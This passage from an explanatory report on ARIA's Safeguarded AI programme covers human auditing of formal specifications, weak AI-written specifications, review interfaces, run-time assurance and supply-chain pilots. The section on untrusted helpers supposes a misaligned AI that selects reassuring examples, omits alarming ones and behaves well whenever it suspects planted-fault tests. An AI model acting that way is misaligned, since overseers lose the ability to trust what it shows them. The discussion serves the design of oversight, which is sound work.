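Siu, Leahy and Mann tested this harder skill in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They taught 62 adults, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, a simple game of capture the flag played on a grid. Each question showed a starting position and an STL specification that limited how the blue player could move. Participants had to decide whether every path that obeyed the specification would win, some would lose, or no path could obey it. They answered 30 questions and earned more for each correct answer.

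Participants got 45% right on average. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would score about 50%. The scoring was slightly harsh, because it counted rejecting a bad specification for the wrong reason as a mistake. More worryingly, participants were usually wrong about specifications that allowed blue to lose, though they were usually right about valid ones. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. An auditor who did the same with a grid controller would approve specifications that allow unsafe behaviour.

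Putting the formulas into indented English or drawing them as decision trees made no measurable difference to participants' accuracy, though they preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were just as confident when wrong as when right.

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do better when they have to work through examples, using a similar game and 55 participants. People in two of the groups had to draw one path that obeyed the specification and lost before calling it invalid, or three paths that obeyed it and won before calling it valid. For one of these groups, software checked whether each path obeyed the specification.

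| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No examples required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Examples, unchecked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Examples, checked by software | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy are too small to distinguish from chance. The scores are higher than in 2023, but participants now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would have earned 50%. Of the paths nobody checked, 34% broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. One participant found a good method of imagining a robot that wanted to be caught and looking for a way it could succeed. Safety auditors need to look for ways a specification can fail, rather than for a winning path that shows it can work.

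Neither experiment resembles a professional audit. Most participants were new to formal logic, had a short tutorial and faced a game they had never seen. Grid engineers would know their system, have weeks to spend and use better tools. But the longest specification in either experiment had only 97 symbols, and the opponents never moved. ARIA's specifications would add probabilities and comparisons with what would have happened if the AI had done nothing.

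Experience seems to help, but familiarity with the subject can mislead. Siu and colleagues report Vinter's finding that computer scientists trained in the specification language Z fell back on informal reasoning when a formula referred to real things. Years of practice predicted accuracy better than type of training. In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's study of Z, students recognised symbols correctly 89% of the time but interpreted incomplete operations correctly only 63%.

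None of this proves that well-equipped experts would fail, but researchers have done little to test whether they would succeed. Siu and colleagues reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or something similar. None of the papers included a test of its specifications on anyone but its own authors.

### When AI writes the specification

Under ARIA's plan, people would often read a specification that an AI had drafted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show that a successful verification can mean very little in that case. They rebuilt an existing system in which an AI writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 164 standard programming tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the attempts. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a condition that referred to a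 separately defined specification, and 94.7% had no condition on their output.

The verifier worked correctly, but the AI had asked it to prove little beyond such things as that the programs would finish running. The AI had not cheated, since the worked example in its instructions contained no condition on the output. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of summarising such a system by the share of programs that the verifier accepts. They also warn that a missing reference does not prove that a condition is empty, so a few of the other 3.4% may have had useful conditions. Even so, the fact that 99% of the programs were "verified" was almost no evidence that they worked.

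A program can detect a missing condition in milliseconds, but a condition that is too weak is harder to detect. Vempaty and colleagues built a system that rejected any program whose proof did not refer to the specification. On two sets of tasks in the Rust language, 11% and 15% of the programs that passed still failed hidden tests. They take this as a sign that specifications often miss part of the requirement, although a faulty test or tool could also be the cause. Their example is a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes.

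Other work finds the same weakness. *Teaching Code LLMs to Reason with Intermediate Formal Specifications* (2026) gives the example of a check that a list's length is at least zero, which is true of every list and so can never reveal a fault. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 made several attempts at writing conditions for the same program, and some were too weak, some too strong and some correct. The verifier accepted the program each time, and only tests exposed the bad conditions.

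An AI that reads a faulty program before specifying it can also copy the fault into the specification. Suppose a controller wrongly allows 500 megawatts on a line rated for 400. An AI that studies the code may conclude that 500 is the intended limit and specify that, in which case the controller will pass verification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) measured this by giving models incorrect programs to specify. The resulting specifications usually failed verification, so the faults were not accepted. When a faulty program did pass, it was more often because the specification copied the fault than because it was too weak to rule the fault out. With GPT-5.5, copying accounted for 82% of these cases. Stronger models wrote fewer invalid specifications but more that were too complex to judge.

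Teams can avoid much of this copying by having the specification written from the requirements before the AI sees any code. They also need to lock the code while the AI works on the specification, so that it can't change the program to fit the specification. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that earlier systems did not check for such changes.

The published error rates are only a rough guide to what ARIA's teams will see, because they come from small programs and newer models may do better. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) notes that when an attempt fails, it is often unclear whether the cause is the specification, the program or the proof search.

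Expert reviewers do not reliably catch errors in specifications written by AI. Lahiri describes a specification by GPT-4 for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and banned duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but it never required the result to contain all the shared elements, so a program that always returned an empty list would pass. An automated check found the omission. In the same evaluation, automated checks found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that were inconsistent because of copying errors.

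A weak specification is dangerous partly because it looks reasonable, and people already lean towards approval. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 specifications and 120 are bad, which is close to the rate at which Vempaty and colleagues' programs failed their tests. Reviewers approve 70% of the good ones and, because they lean towards approval, 60% of the bad ones. This leaves 616 good specifications and 72 bad ones, so the review has rejected 264 good specifications and lowered the bad share only from 12% to about 10%. The approval rates are invented, but any review that approves good and bad drafts at nearly the same rate will lower the bad share only slightly.

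### Interfaces that ask easier questions

ARIA is paying for interfaces to make this judgement easier. In its February 2025 call, ARIA sought teams to work on them for 30 months, with a decision after 12 months on whether to continue. The work included eliciting specifications from stakeholders, helping experts audit and edit models, revising specifications in response to counterexamples, and letting people look through sample runs. ARIA has since selected teams. Ammann's 2026 thesis adds tools that let people move between text and diagrams, point out edge cases and hidden assumptions, and record where each choice came from and how it changed.

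The experiments suggest that the aids deserving most effort are those that ask people to judge one case at a time. People are much better at this than at foreseeing everything a formula permits. Greenman and colleagues showed students a formula and a single sequence of events, and asked whether the sequence satisfied the formula. Only 64 of the students' 513 answers in 2021 revealed a misconception, as did 4 of the researchers' 116. An interface can make the question easier still by hiding the formula and asking only whether a particular outcome is acceptable.

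TiCoder, a system that Lahiri describes, lets a user settle an ambiguity in a request without reading any code. The user asks for a program in ordinary language, and an AI writes several candidates. TiCoder then finds an input on which the candidates disagree and asks the user whether a particular output is right. If the user requested the shared elements of two lists, TiCoder might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every candidate that keeps duplicates.

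In a controlled study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written programs with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and they found the work less tiring. This is the best evidence that an interface can help people check whether software matches what they meant. But the study was small and used short programming tasks where the right answer to each question was easy to see. A question about an electricity grid might be whether a particular village should lose power for 20 minutes to prevent a wider blackout, and a quick "yes" or "no" would not settle that.

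TiCoder also can't reveal a misreading of the request that all the candidates share, because the user gets questions only about points where the candidates differ. Drawing the candidates from models made by different companies would reduce this risk, but those models were trained on much of the same text and may produce the same misreadings.

Answers about single cases can also measure how much a specification leaves open. Lahiri describes a score that takes correct examples, deliberately damages them, and measures the share of damaged versions that the specification rejects. For example, the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] share the elements [2, 3], and damaged results might be [], [2], [2, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. GPT-4's specification rejects the last two, because one contains a duplicate and the other contains 4, which is missing from the first list. It accepts the first two, so it scores 50%.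 The corrected specification rejects all four and scores 100%. People can compare these scores without reading either specification, but a high score shows only that the specification rejects the mistakes someone thought to include. For a grid, engineers could damage a record of a well-handled storm by adding an overloaded cable or a hospital without power, and check that the specification rejects each version.

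Adding reviewers helps less than one might expect unless objections come with examples. If each of five independent reviewers approves a bad specification 60% of the time, a majority will approve it 68% of the time, so majority voting is worse than relying on one reviewer. If any single objection blocked approval, only 8% of bad specifications would pass, but only 17% of good ones would pass if each reviewer approves a good specification 70% of the time. A better rule would require an objector to describe an unacceptable event that the specification permits. Software can check that the specification permits the event, which filters out objections based on a misreading, and the group can then discuss whether the event is unacceptable. Participants in Hurley and colleagues' study found such examples hard to produce unaided, so producing them is a natural job for AI.

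Other tools take a similar approach, but with less evidence about their users. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which generates examples of what an STL formula means so that the person who wrote it can compare them with what they intended and revise the formula. The paper's authors found the tool useful in their own work on formulas for critical driving situations, even though they already knew logic. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), people label sequences of events as acceptable or not and answer questions in ordinary language, and the software works out a formula that fits, so they never have to write one.

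The table sets out the aids and the evidence from users.

| Aid | What the person does | Evidence from users |
|---|---|---|
| English text or decision tree | Reads the specification in another form | No measurable gain among 62 people (Siu and colleagues) |
| Self-made examples | Draws cases that the specification permits | No measurable gain among 55 people (Hurley and colleagues) |
| Machine-chosen examples | Answers yes or no about cases where candidates disagree | Correct judgements rose from 40% to 84% among 15 developers (Lahiri) |
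| Generated examples of a formula's meaning | Compares them with what they intended | The authors' own use (STL Debugger) |
| Diagrams and provenance | Inspects the structure and history of a model | Goals of ARIA's interface work |

ARIA's measure of success may not show which aids work. Under its call, the programme's other teams will review each interface for relevance, usefulness and performance, and those reviews will decide whether it has succeeded. Siu's participants would have given the English version a good review, but it did not measurably improve their accuracy. ARIA could learn more by planting known faults in a set of specifications and counting how many each team finds with and without the new tools. The faults could include omissions, such as a missing duty to keep hospitals supplied.

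### From full review to selective review

Better interfaces would not reduce the amount people have to review. The 2024 plan called for nearly full human review, with people going through the AI's patches and, as Dalrymple wanted, also auditing the world models as a whole. This is workable when an assistant makes a few dozen proposals a day, but Ammann's plan has fleets of agents producing work faster than any team could read it.

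Her interfaces are therefore meant to show people the decisions they need to make and direct their attention to where it is most needed. She still wants the rest to be legible enough for thorough review. Since people would not look at everything, even though they could, something else would have to select what they look at.

If an AI chooses which changes people review, its omissions are hard to detect. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a day, and 20 of them alter what a specification allows. An AI flags 18 of the 20 for careful review. To check the AI, people also read 50 randomly chosen unflagged changes each day. They will find one of the two missed changes only about once in 100 days. Planting changes known to alter what the specification allows would reveal the AI's error rate much sooner, provided the AI could not tell them from the rest.

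The proof checker could instead help select which changes people read. If a change affects only a proof, nobody needs to read it. If a change makes a specification stricter, for example by lowering a limit on harm from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, the checker can confirm that anything satisfying the new version also satisfies the old one. Such a change might make it impossible to find a controller, but it cannot introduce a new danger. People could then concentrate on changes that loosen a specification or that the checker cannot compare. A new definition of "Harmed" or a new rating for a cable in the world model would usually fall in this group. This method does not rely on an AI's opinion of what matters, and the versioned, proof-aware database that ARIA is funding looks well suited to it.

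No filter that selects changes for review can catch a change that nobody proposed. If the agents never add patients on home ventilators to the definition of harm, the filter has nothing to flag. Reviewers therefore need time to examine each specification as a whole, as the 2024 plan intended, even if they no longer look at every patch.

### When the helper is also untrusted

The AI in these schemes drafts the specification, translates it, chooses the examples and flags the changes. A checker protects people from an AI that writes bad proofs, but not from one that does these other tasks badly. For example, if the AI picks ten reassuring examples and leaves out the alarming one, it has not said anything false that a program could detect.

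An unreliable AI is easier to guard against than a misaligned one, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Careless omissions vary, so a second model will catch some of what the first one missed. A misaligned AI could leave out the same kind of example every time, and it could behave well whenever it suspected that people were testing it with planted faults. Selecting examples mechanically helps against both problems, which is a reason to prefer methods like TiCoder's search for disagreements over asking an AI to choose what people see.

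Ammann acknowledges that the gain from AI depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She plans to keep checking whether alignment methods work as models become more capable or developers change how they build them.

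## Approving a system and watching it run

Human oversight of a grid's AI controller can mean deciding whether to put it in charge of the grid, or watching it from a control room and stepping in when it is about to make a mistake. ARIA's plans leave the first job to people, who can spend weeks studying the specification, the world model and the proven bound on harm. The plans give software most of the second job, where there may be only seconds to act.

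### The sociotechnical gate

In the first version of the 2024 thesis, Dalrymple assigned the decision to deploy to a "sociotechnical gate", a set of procedures by which diverse groups of stakeholders would say "go" or "no-go" to every new deployment, release or publication. Given the AI's proven bound on the risk, they were to make sure that benefits exceeded risks on average across everything that might happen.

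A proven bound cannot settle that question alone. It covers only the risk, so someone still has to estimate what the controller would save in fuel and bills. The true risk may also be far below the bound, as it was for the weaker of the two valid certificates in the storm example. Stakeholders who saw only that bound might reject a good system. Simulations can help them tell whether a high bound comes from a dangerous controller or a weak proof.

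When Dalrymple revised the thesis later in 2024, he kept the go/no-go decisions but no longer tied them to expected benefit. Stakeholders could then refuse a system on other grounds, for example because one village would bear most of the risk, but he did not give them another standard for approving a system.

### The planned board

The £18m machine-learning award would have added a second check. Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to control what the winning organisation published or released. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that AI's expected benefits to humanity substantially exceeded the risks. By April 2025, ARIA had extended the board's remit to cover the technology's development, and changed its mission to ensuring that decisions served "humanity and society at large". The wider remit was sensible, since a dangerous model can leak before anyone decides to release it. But the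 new mission was vaguer, so it would have been harder to show that a board had failed.

The board would have decided whether a model or method could leave the secure laboratory. Even if the board had approved a release, the people who depend on a particular grid could have refused to let a particular controller run it.

ARIA left the design of the board to the applicants, who had to propose its powers, a way to choose and replace its members, and incentives for members to fulfil their duties. In its June 2025 call, ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for organisational questions like these and only 10 for technical ones. Applicants also had to show at least £3.6m in conditional commitments from other funders and explain how they would raise money without weakening their governance.

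ARIA cancelled the competition before choosing a winner, so the board was never set up. In ARIA's interview about the change, Dalrymple did not discuss a replacement. ARIA has less need for such a board in its own work, because the board's main purpose was to guard models that ARIA no longer plans to fund. The companies that supply models to the programme's teams make their own release decisions.

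### Who decides under the 2026 plan

In her thesis, Ammann asks which institutions could keep the technology accountable and open to challenge once it is in use. She does not answer the question, and she does not include a gate, a board or a go/no-go decision. One of her examples is a regulator accepting a company's safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for its purpose. She adds that the regulator would need good reason to believe that the proof is about that particular system.

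In practice, the decision would therefore fall to whoever runs the system, within legal limits. For a grid, that means the operator and the energy regulator, and for verified software, each organisation that installs it.

One advantage over the 2024 gate is that a regulator can order an operator to switch a controller off, which a panel convened by a research programme could not do. But people who might have taken part in the gate, such as patients on ventilators at home, now have a say only if the operator or regulator gives them one.

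In October 2024, ARIA set aside £1m for projects that would further evaluate the effects on society, and expected to invite proposals around late 2026. In November 2026, however, its funding page showed only the cybersecurity call as open.

### How the backup takes over

People would still approve individual decisions in some applications. Ammann describes planning tools that give a person recommendations with guarantees, and the person can accept or reject each recommendation. For systems that act on their own, she describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three working together.

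This arrangement is known as the Simplex architecture. In its original form, engineers verify the backup in advance, and it takes over when the more capable main controller threatens to do something unsafe. Dalrymple cited a newer version, which Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, designed for controllers that nobody has verified. ("CPS" stands for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment.) It repeats four steps:

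1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The backup draws up a plan that starts with this action and then brings the system to a condition in which it can safely remain.
3. A run-time verifier uses the world model to check that the plan is safe whatever happens, within the range of events the model allows.
4. If the plan passes, the system takes the action and stores the rest of the plan. If the check fails or runs out of time, the system follows the plan it stored at the previous step.

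Suppose an island town draws 60 megawatts through a cable that could fail at any moment. Its standby generator takes ten minutes to start, so the town's battery must always hold at least 10 megawatt-hours (MWh). The battery now holds 14 MWh, and the main controller is about to sell some of that energy.

| Proposed sale | Charge left after the sale | Verifier's finding | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
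| 3 MWh | 11 MWh | The backup could still recover | The sale goes ahead |
| 3 MWh | 8 MWh | Power could run out after eight minutes | The backup keeps 11 MWh in reserve |
| 1 MWh | 10 MWh | The check runs out of time | The backup keeps 11 MWh in reserve |
| 1 MWh | 10 MWh | The backup could still recover | The sale goes ahead |

The second sale would not have caused a blackout by itself, since the cable was still working, but it would have left the town with no way to recover if the cable failed. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the same point with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. A verifier that acted only after a limit was broken would be too late.

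The system is provably safe because it starts with a safe plan and the verifier replaces that plan only with another safe one, so there is always a safe plan to follow. Neither controller has to be reliable, because the verifier checks what they propose. In a simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered 15 F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two collided when the networks flew without the verifier, but with it all 15 stayed at least 1,500 feet apart.

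This proof would also hold for a verifier that rejected every proposal, in which case the island would never sell any power. Mehmood and colleagues therefore prove separately that the main controller keeps control under three conditions: all its actions are recoverable, the backup always finds a safe plan when one exists, and the verifier always recognises that plan. Real backups and verifiers will not fully meet the last two conditions, so the system will sometimes reject useful actions that were safe.

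Dalrymple asked that the backup be "very likely" to recover, which is slightly weaker than what Mehmood and colleagues ask for. A controller that acts once a minute takes 525,600 actions a year, so in the worst case, the risk from each action would have to stay below about two in a trillion to keep the yearly risk below one in a million.

The arrangement could also make approval easier. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers do not have to repeat the safety verification when they change the main controller. Stakeholders could approve the world model, the specification, the verifier and the backup, then let engineers improve the main controller without further approval. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers should still have some confidence in the main controller.

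A safe backup is much easier to find for some systems than for others. A car can pull over and a drone can land. For fast aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues suggest flying in circles that do not cross, which gives people time to intervene. Switching off a power grid would cause the blackout that the backup is meant to prevent. The backup therefore has to keep balancing supply and demand, and the verifier has to predict whether it can.

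The verifier also needs to look far enough ahead. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that earlier work mostly guards against immediate dangers such as collisions and does not check whether a vehicle can still complete its mission. A grid verifier that looked one hour ahead could approve a sale at three o'clock that left too little power for the evening peak at six. Looking further ahead takes more computing, so the check is more likely to run out of time.

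Even so, checking one plan at a time is often feasible when a proof about every possible situation is not. For this reason, *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends run-time enforcement to complement pre-deployment testing and verification.

### When the data contradict the model

Like the proof checker, the run-time verifier cannot detect errors in the world model. Suppose demand on the island has grown to 72 megawatts, but the world model still puts it at 60. The verifier will allow the battery to fall to 10 MWh, which now lasts only 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If the cable then fails, the town will be dark for 100 seconds before the generator starts, even though the verifier and the backup both worked as designed.

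ARIA therefore wants a separate monitor that compares incoming data with the model. Dalrymple suggested watching the quantities that the safety proof relies on. On the island, the monitor would raise an alarm at the first reading above 60 megawatts.

Wrong probabilities take longer to detect. Suppose the storm model again gives the backlog of faults a 10% chance of rising each hour when the true chance is 20%, and the monitor raises an alarm if the backlog rises in at least four of ten hours. The monitor will miss the error 88% of the time. With 100 hours of data and a threshold of 17 rises, it will catch the error about 81% of the time, with a 2% chance of a false alarm if the model is right. Collecting that much data may take several storms.

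After an alarm, people have to find out whether a sensor is faulty or the world has changed. If the world has changed, they correct the model, revise the specification if necessary and have the AI look for a new proof. In its February 2025 call, ARIA asked for interfaces to support monitoring and these revisions. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann says how quickly people should respond, or whether the controller should keep running while they investigate.

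False alarms could make people slow to respond. If a monitor checks 1,000 quantities every minute, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm, it will produce about 526 false alarms a year. If the model fails twice a year, fewer than one alarm in 200 is genuine, and engineers may well start to dismiss the alarms.

### Whether a person could respond in time

A warning can also come too late for anyone to act on. Hobbs and colleagues describe how, in May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn in an F-16 over Arizona. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A recorded voice in the cockpit warned about the altitude, and an instructor in another aircraft radioed three times for the student to recover. At the third call, an automatic system took control, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than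 3,000 feet above the ground.

The student could not hear the warnings. The instructor saw and understood the danger but had only a radio, much like a supervisor watching a fast-moving fault on a screen. The automatic system saved the aircraft because it did not need either of them to act. ARIA's backup would work the same way, taking over when verification fails even if no one in the control room responds.

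One successful rescue does not show how often such systems step in needlessly or fail to step in. It is also little evidence about the job that ARIA leaves to people, because in the F-16 a machine took over from a person. When data contradict ARIA's world model, a person may have to take over a grid that a machine has run for months without help, and must first work out what has gone wrong.

The backup offers less protection in that situation, because its plans depend on the same faulty model. On the island, it would preserve a reserve that was too small. Engineers could reduce this danger by letting the alarm trigger a cautious response. As soon as demand passed 60 megawatts, the system could stop all sales and start the generator, before anyone knew why demand had risen. But designers can prepare such responses only for the kinds of error they foresee and measure.

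For other errors, the backup has to keep the grid stable until people understand the problem. Operators could find out how long that takes by running drills with realistic, unannounced faults. If engineers usually need 40 minutes to diagnose a fault, a backup that can keep the grid stable for only 20 is inadequate, and stakeholders should know that before they approve the system.

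## Pilot projects in energy, medicine, transport and other physical systems

ARIA's pilot projects began with the work assigned to humans. In the first phase, which had a budget of £5.4m, nine teams asked people who run physical systems what they knew and needed. The teams were to draft world models and specifications by hand, because the AI tools did not exist yet. ARIA planned to bring in the AI in a second phase, but dropped that phase when it redirected the programme towards cybersecurity.

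### Choosing fields that experts already understand

Dalrymple's revised thesis for ARIA, *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), gives grid balancing, supply chains, clinical trials and 5G radio as examples of fields for an early demonstration. In its August 2024 call for applications, ARIA listed seven criteria it expected a suitable field to meet. The last column of the table applies these criteria to a power grid as an illustration.

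| Criterion | What ARIA wanted | A power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Scalability | Versions of one problem, from simple to complex | One street, then a town, then the country |
| Known in principle | No unsolved science, and adequate measurements | Engineers understand power flow, but there are many parts |
| Predictable in principle | Small errors in the starting data do not swamp the forecast | Forecasts of tomorrow's demand are usually close |
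| Need for high trust | Unreliability now keeps AI out | Operators fear blackouts |
| No bias, or a plan to deal with it | AI does not absorb and amplify unfair patterns | Old repair records may favour some districts |
| Large scale | Full deployment worth billions of pounds | Savings across a national electricity supply |
| Existing baseline | A present method to compare with | Today's dispatch procedure |

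ARIA judged whether a field was "known in principle" by looking for a solid informal consensus among scientists. This was sensible for a first demonstration, because experts can audit a model only if they understand what it describes. It also limits what a success could prove. If grid engineers audited a model well, that would be little evidence that epidemiologists could do the same for a new virus.

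Comparing a new method with the existing one makes the results depend less on anyone's judgement. Engineers can run both methods on the same recorded storm and count the homes that lose power, without reading a formula. However, this comparison covers only the dangers in the records, so experts still have to think of the others.

ARIA also had to use its own judgement. Its list of possible fields included weather prediction, although weather is a textbook example of a system in which small errors grow quickly. It also included long-term research planning, where nobody can know the results in advance. For vaccine and drug supply chains, ARIA wanted specifications that reflected public health rather than profit. It made that choice, which many people would agree with, before any stakeholders had deliberated.

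ARIA left verified software off the list. It considered verified software highly suitable for a simplified workflow, in which the specification already contains the world model, but thought the AI community already saw it as possible and valuable. Less than two years later, software security became the programme's main application. The physical pilots therefore remain the main source of evidence about the harder job of modelling the world outside the computer.

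### The work that people did by hand

ARIA invited product developers to study a field and prepare to build something for it, and customers, such as grid operators, to describe their current operations and comment on the developers' work. Projects could last 12 to 15 months and had to finish by the end of March 2026.

Each developer was to collect data or simulators, find out what customers considered safe, and either write models and specifications or find existing ones. The models would form a "curriculum" from easy to hard versions of a problem. Developers also had to design tests for future controllers and set out a credible route to deployment. ARIA started this work early so that users' needs could shape the tools.

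The hand-written specifications were also intended as benchmarks for the whole programme. ARIA promised to tailor its AI systems to these problems. That would have made them more useful to the pilot teams, but it would also have made good results weaker evidence that the systems would work on other problems. ARIA could have avoided this by reserving some problems for testing.

ARIA's funding page archives the call without naming the nine winning teams, but announcements by the teams and their universities identify seven:

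- HASH, a software start-up, leads SAILS, on chemical and drug supply chains.
- The University of Oxford leads SAGEflex, on coordinating electric cars, heat pumps and batteries.
- Another Oxford group leads BPAI, on AI that analyses and automates business processes.
- The University of York leads SAFER-ADS, on automated driving.
- Lindus Health (2025), a company that runs clinical trials, works on trial design with Nobuko Yoshida's group at Oxford.
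- Net AI, a spin-out from the University of Edinburgh, works on mobile phone networks.
- Mind Foundry, an AI company, works with the engineering firm WSP on maintaining bridges and other structures, which are now over 50 years old on average.

### Supply chains and the knowledge nobody wrote down

SAILS has published the fullest account of its work. HASH's *Safeguarded AI for Supply Chains* (2025) describes SAILS as a joint project with Oxford's Department of Computer Science. Pickering's *AI Adoption in Biopharmaceutical Supply Chains* (2025) reported early findings from interviews with more than 35 people. By the end of 2025, the team had held more than 100 interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies, according to HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains*.

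Drug supply chains are a demanding test. Many medicines made from living cells must stay between 2 and 8°C, and a short breach can mean writing off a whole shipment. Companies often cannot move stock between countries, even when the product is chemically identical, because labels and approvals differ. Some new treatments are made from a patient's own cells, so there is no spare stock to send if a delivery fails.

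The people HASH interviewed largely agreed that experts spend much of their time compiling data and have to make urgent decisions before the information arrives. They disagreed about AI. Some companies wanted supply chains that detect a disruption and respond with little human involvement, while others used AI only for small tasks such as drafting meeting minutes. Company size did not explain the difference.

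The hardest knowledge to capture was how people make decisions. Companies record orders, deliveries and test results, but planners often keep in their heads how they weighed a risk or when they could bend a rule. They also correct their software by hand, for example when they know that forecasts for one country are always too high, that the pandemic years distort the averages, or that the system does not yet include an upcoming tariff.

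In ARIA's interview *HASH* (2026), Dei Vilkinsons says that a process that looks like 10 steps may really have 50 steps, 20 branches and several policies for escalating problems. If each branch were an independent choice between two options, the process would have over a million possible routes. Ciaran Morinan, HASH's chief technology officer, adds that it could take a while to find out that two people meant completely different things by "model" or "specification".

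These findings show a weakness in ARIA's criteria, which excluded fields with unsolved science more effectively than fields with undocumented practice. Supply chains are "known in principle" because running one requires no undiscovered science. But ARIA tested whether experts agree, and experts can agree without any of them having written down what they do.

Interviews can recover some of this practice, but people may forget to mention rules they follow without thinking. A team could find more of these rules by showing planners a simulated shortage, asking what they would do, and comparing their answers with the draft model's. Each difference would come from either a planner's mistake or something missing from the model.

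### Synthetic data and real companies

HASH worked with Oxford and other ARIA-funded teams to turn a library of supply-chain processes into mathematical models. Companies are reluctant to release their data, which can reveal trade secrets, so the team also generated realistic synthetic data. This let the team build prototypes without waiting for long security reviews.

Vilkinsons says that HASH needs experts' knowledge to create realistic simulations. The resulting synthetic data therefore cannot show whether the experts were right. If planners believe that customs clearance takes three days when it often takes ten, the same error could enter both the model and the data used to test it, and the test would not reveal it. HASH accepts that it still needs real company data to validate a product properly.

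Getting those data was the most consistent obstacle to a pilot. Some factory machines store their records only locally, and suppliers may refuse to share theirs. Some companies were replacing their main business software and had no capacity for an experiment. HASH responded by choosing pilots with clearer decision rules and less need for new hardware, and by offering its software free to pilot partners. This makes an early success more likely but moves the pilots away from the decisions that depend most on unwritten knowledge.

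### Six uses and their safety criteria

The SAILS team described six possible uses in detail. For each, it listed what a world model would need to contain and which outcomes would be unacceptable.

| Use | What AI would recommend or do | One of the safety criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | Reroute or pause a shipment that is warming up | Never recommend an action that increases the risk of a breach |
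| Scaling up a recipe | Set mixing speeds, temperatures and times | Stay within the equipment's safe limits |
| Supplier management | Audit a supplier or move orders to another | Do not interrupt critical supplies by switching |
| Production planning | Set production rates and expected transport times | Respect limits on staff and machines |
| Capacity for the next 5–10 years | Open, close or combine sites | Avoid a significant shortfall in supply |
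| Response to disruption | Speed up, redirect or rework stock | Avoid disproportionate harm to a region or patient group |

Some safety requirements would be easy to formalise. A maximum pressure is a number, and a sensor can detect when it is exceeded. "Disproportionate harm" is much harder to formalise, because people first have to decide how much harm to one group would be out of proportion to the benefit to others.

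Criteria that sound reasonable separately can also conflict. For temperature control, HASH wants the AI never to increase the risk of a breach, and also to meet patients' overall needs when it redirects a product. Suppose a clinic will run out of a drug in three days. The usual route takes five days and has a 1% risk of a breach, while a faster one takes two days and has a 3% risk. The first criterion rules out the faster route, even though it has a 97% chance of delivering a usable product in time and the usual route would arrive too late. An expert might approve both criteria and not notice the conflict until somebody tried to satisfy them together.

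Taken literally, one requirement in HASH's list for long-range planning is that a company invests significantly in supply it does not need. HASH obviously means the opposite, and human readers correct the mistake without thinking, but an AI that translated the sentence faithfully would produce a specification that requires unnecessary factories.

HASH also quotes large figures for the possible benefits, including an estimate that breaches of temperature limits cost the pharmaceutical industry over $35bn a year. These figures describe the size of the problem, not what a SAILS model or controller achieved.

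### Planners who want to approve each decision

Many of the people HASH interviewed did not see full automation as desirable in the near term. They wanted to check, approve and edit an AI's decisions before they took effect. ARIA's theses, by contrast, describe not having to approve each action as a benefit.

Part of the disagreement may be about present tools, which are often difficult to edit and give no reasons for their recommendations. Users sometimes repeat the whole analysis by hand, so the AI adds to their work even when it rarely makes mistakes. A proof certificate could spare them the part of the analysis that follows logically from the model. It could not show whether the model's planning figures match what happens in the factory, and such mismatches are among the faults users already correct by hand.

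Editing a plan also complicates its guarantee. If an AI's certified plan sends 500 doses to one city and a planner changes the number to 300, the certificate no longer applies. The planner's version could still be safe, but software would have to check it before it took effect, just as a run-time verifier checks a controller's actions.

HASH proposes to introduce autonomy in stages. A company would first combine its data and document its decisions. It would then add monitoring, forecasts and recommendations that people approve or reject, and the system would record their reasons. The AI would act alone only after that, on suitable decisions, and people could always override it. Each rejected recommendation could reveal a rule that the model lacks, so the missing knowledge would be added gradually. But the early stages involve no automated action to verify, so a company could benefit from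 them for years without testing ARIA's central idea.

### From a description to a model that runs

A supply-chain model has to combine things that change in different ways. Trucks compete for loading bays, temperatures drift, and customs delays are partly random. According to the project notebook of Ink & Switch, a research lab working on the programme's tools, ARIA's teams are investing in stochastic dynamic coloured Petri nets to describe such systems. In these nets, the tokens that move between places carry data ("coloured"), the data can change continuously ("dynamic"), and events can happen at random ("stochastic").

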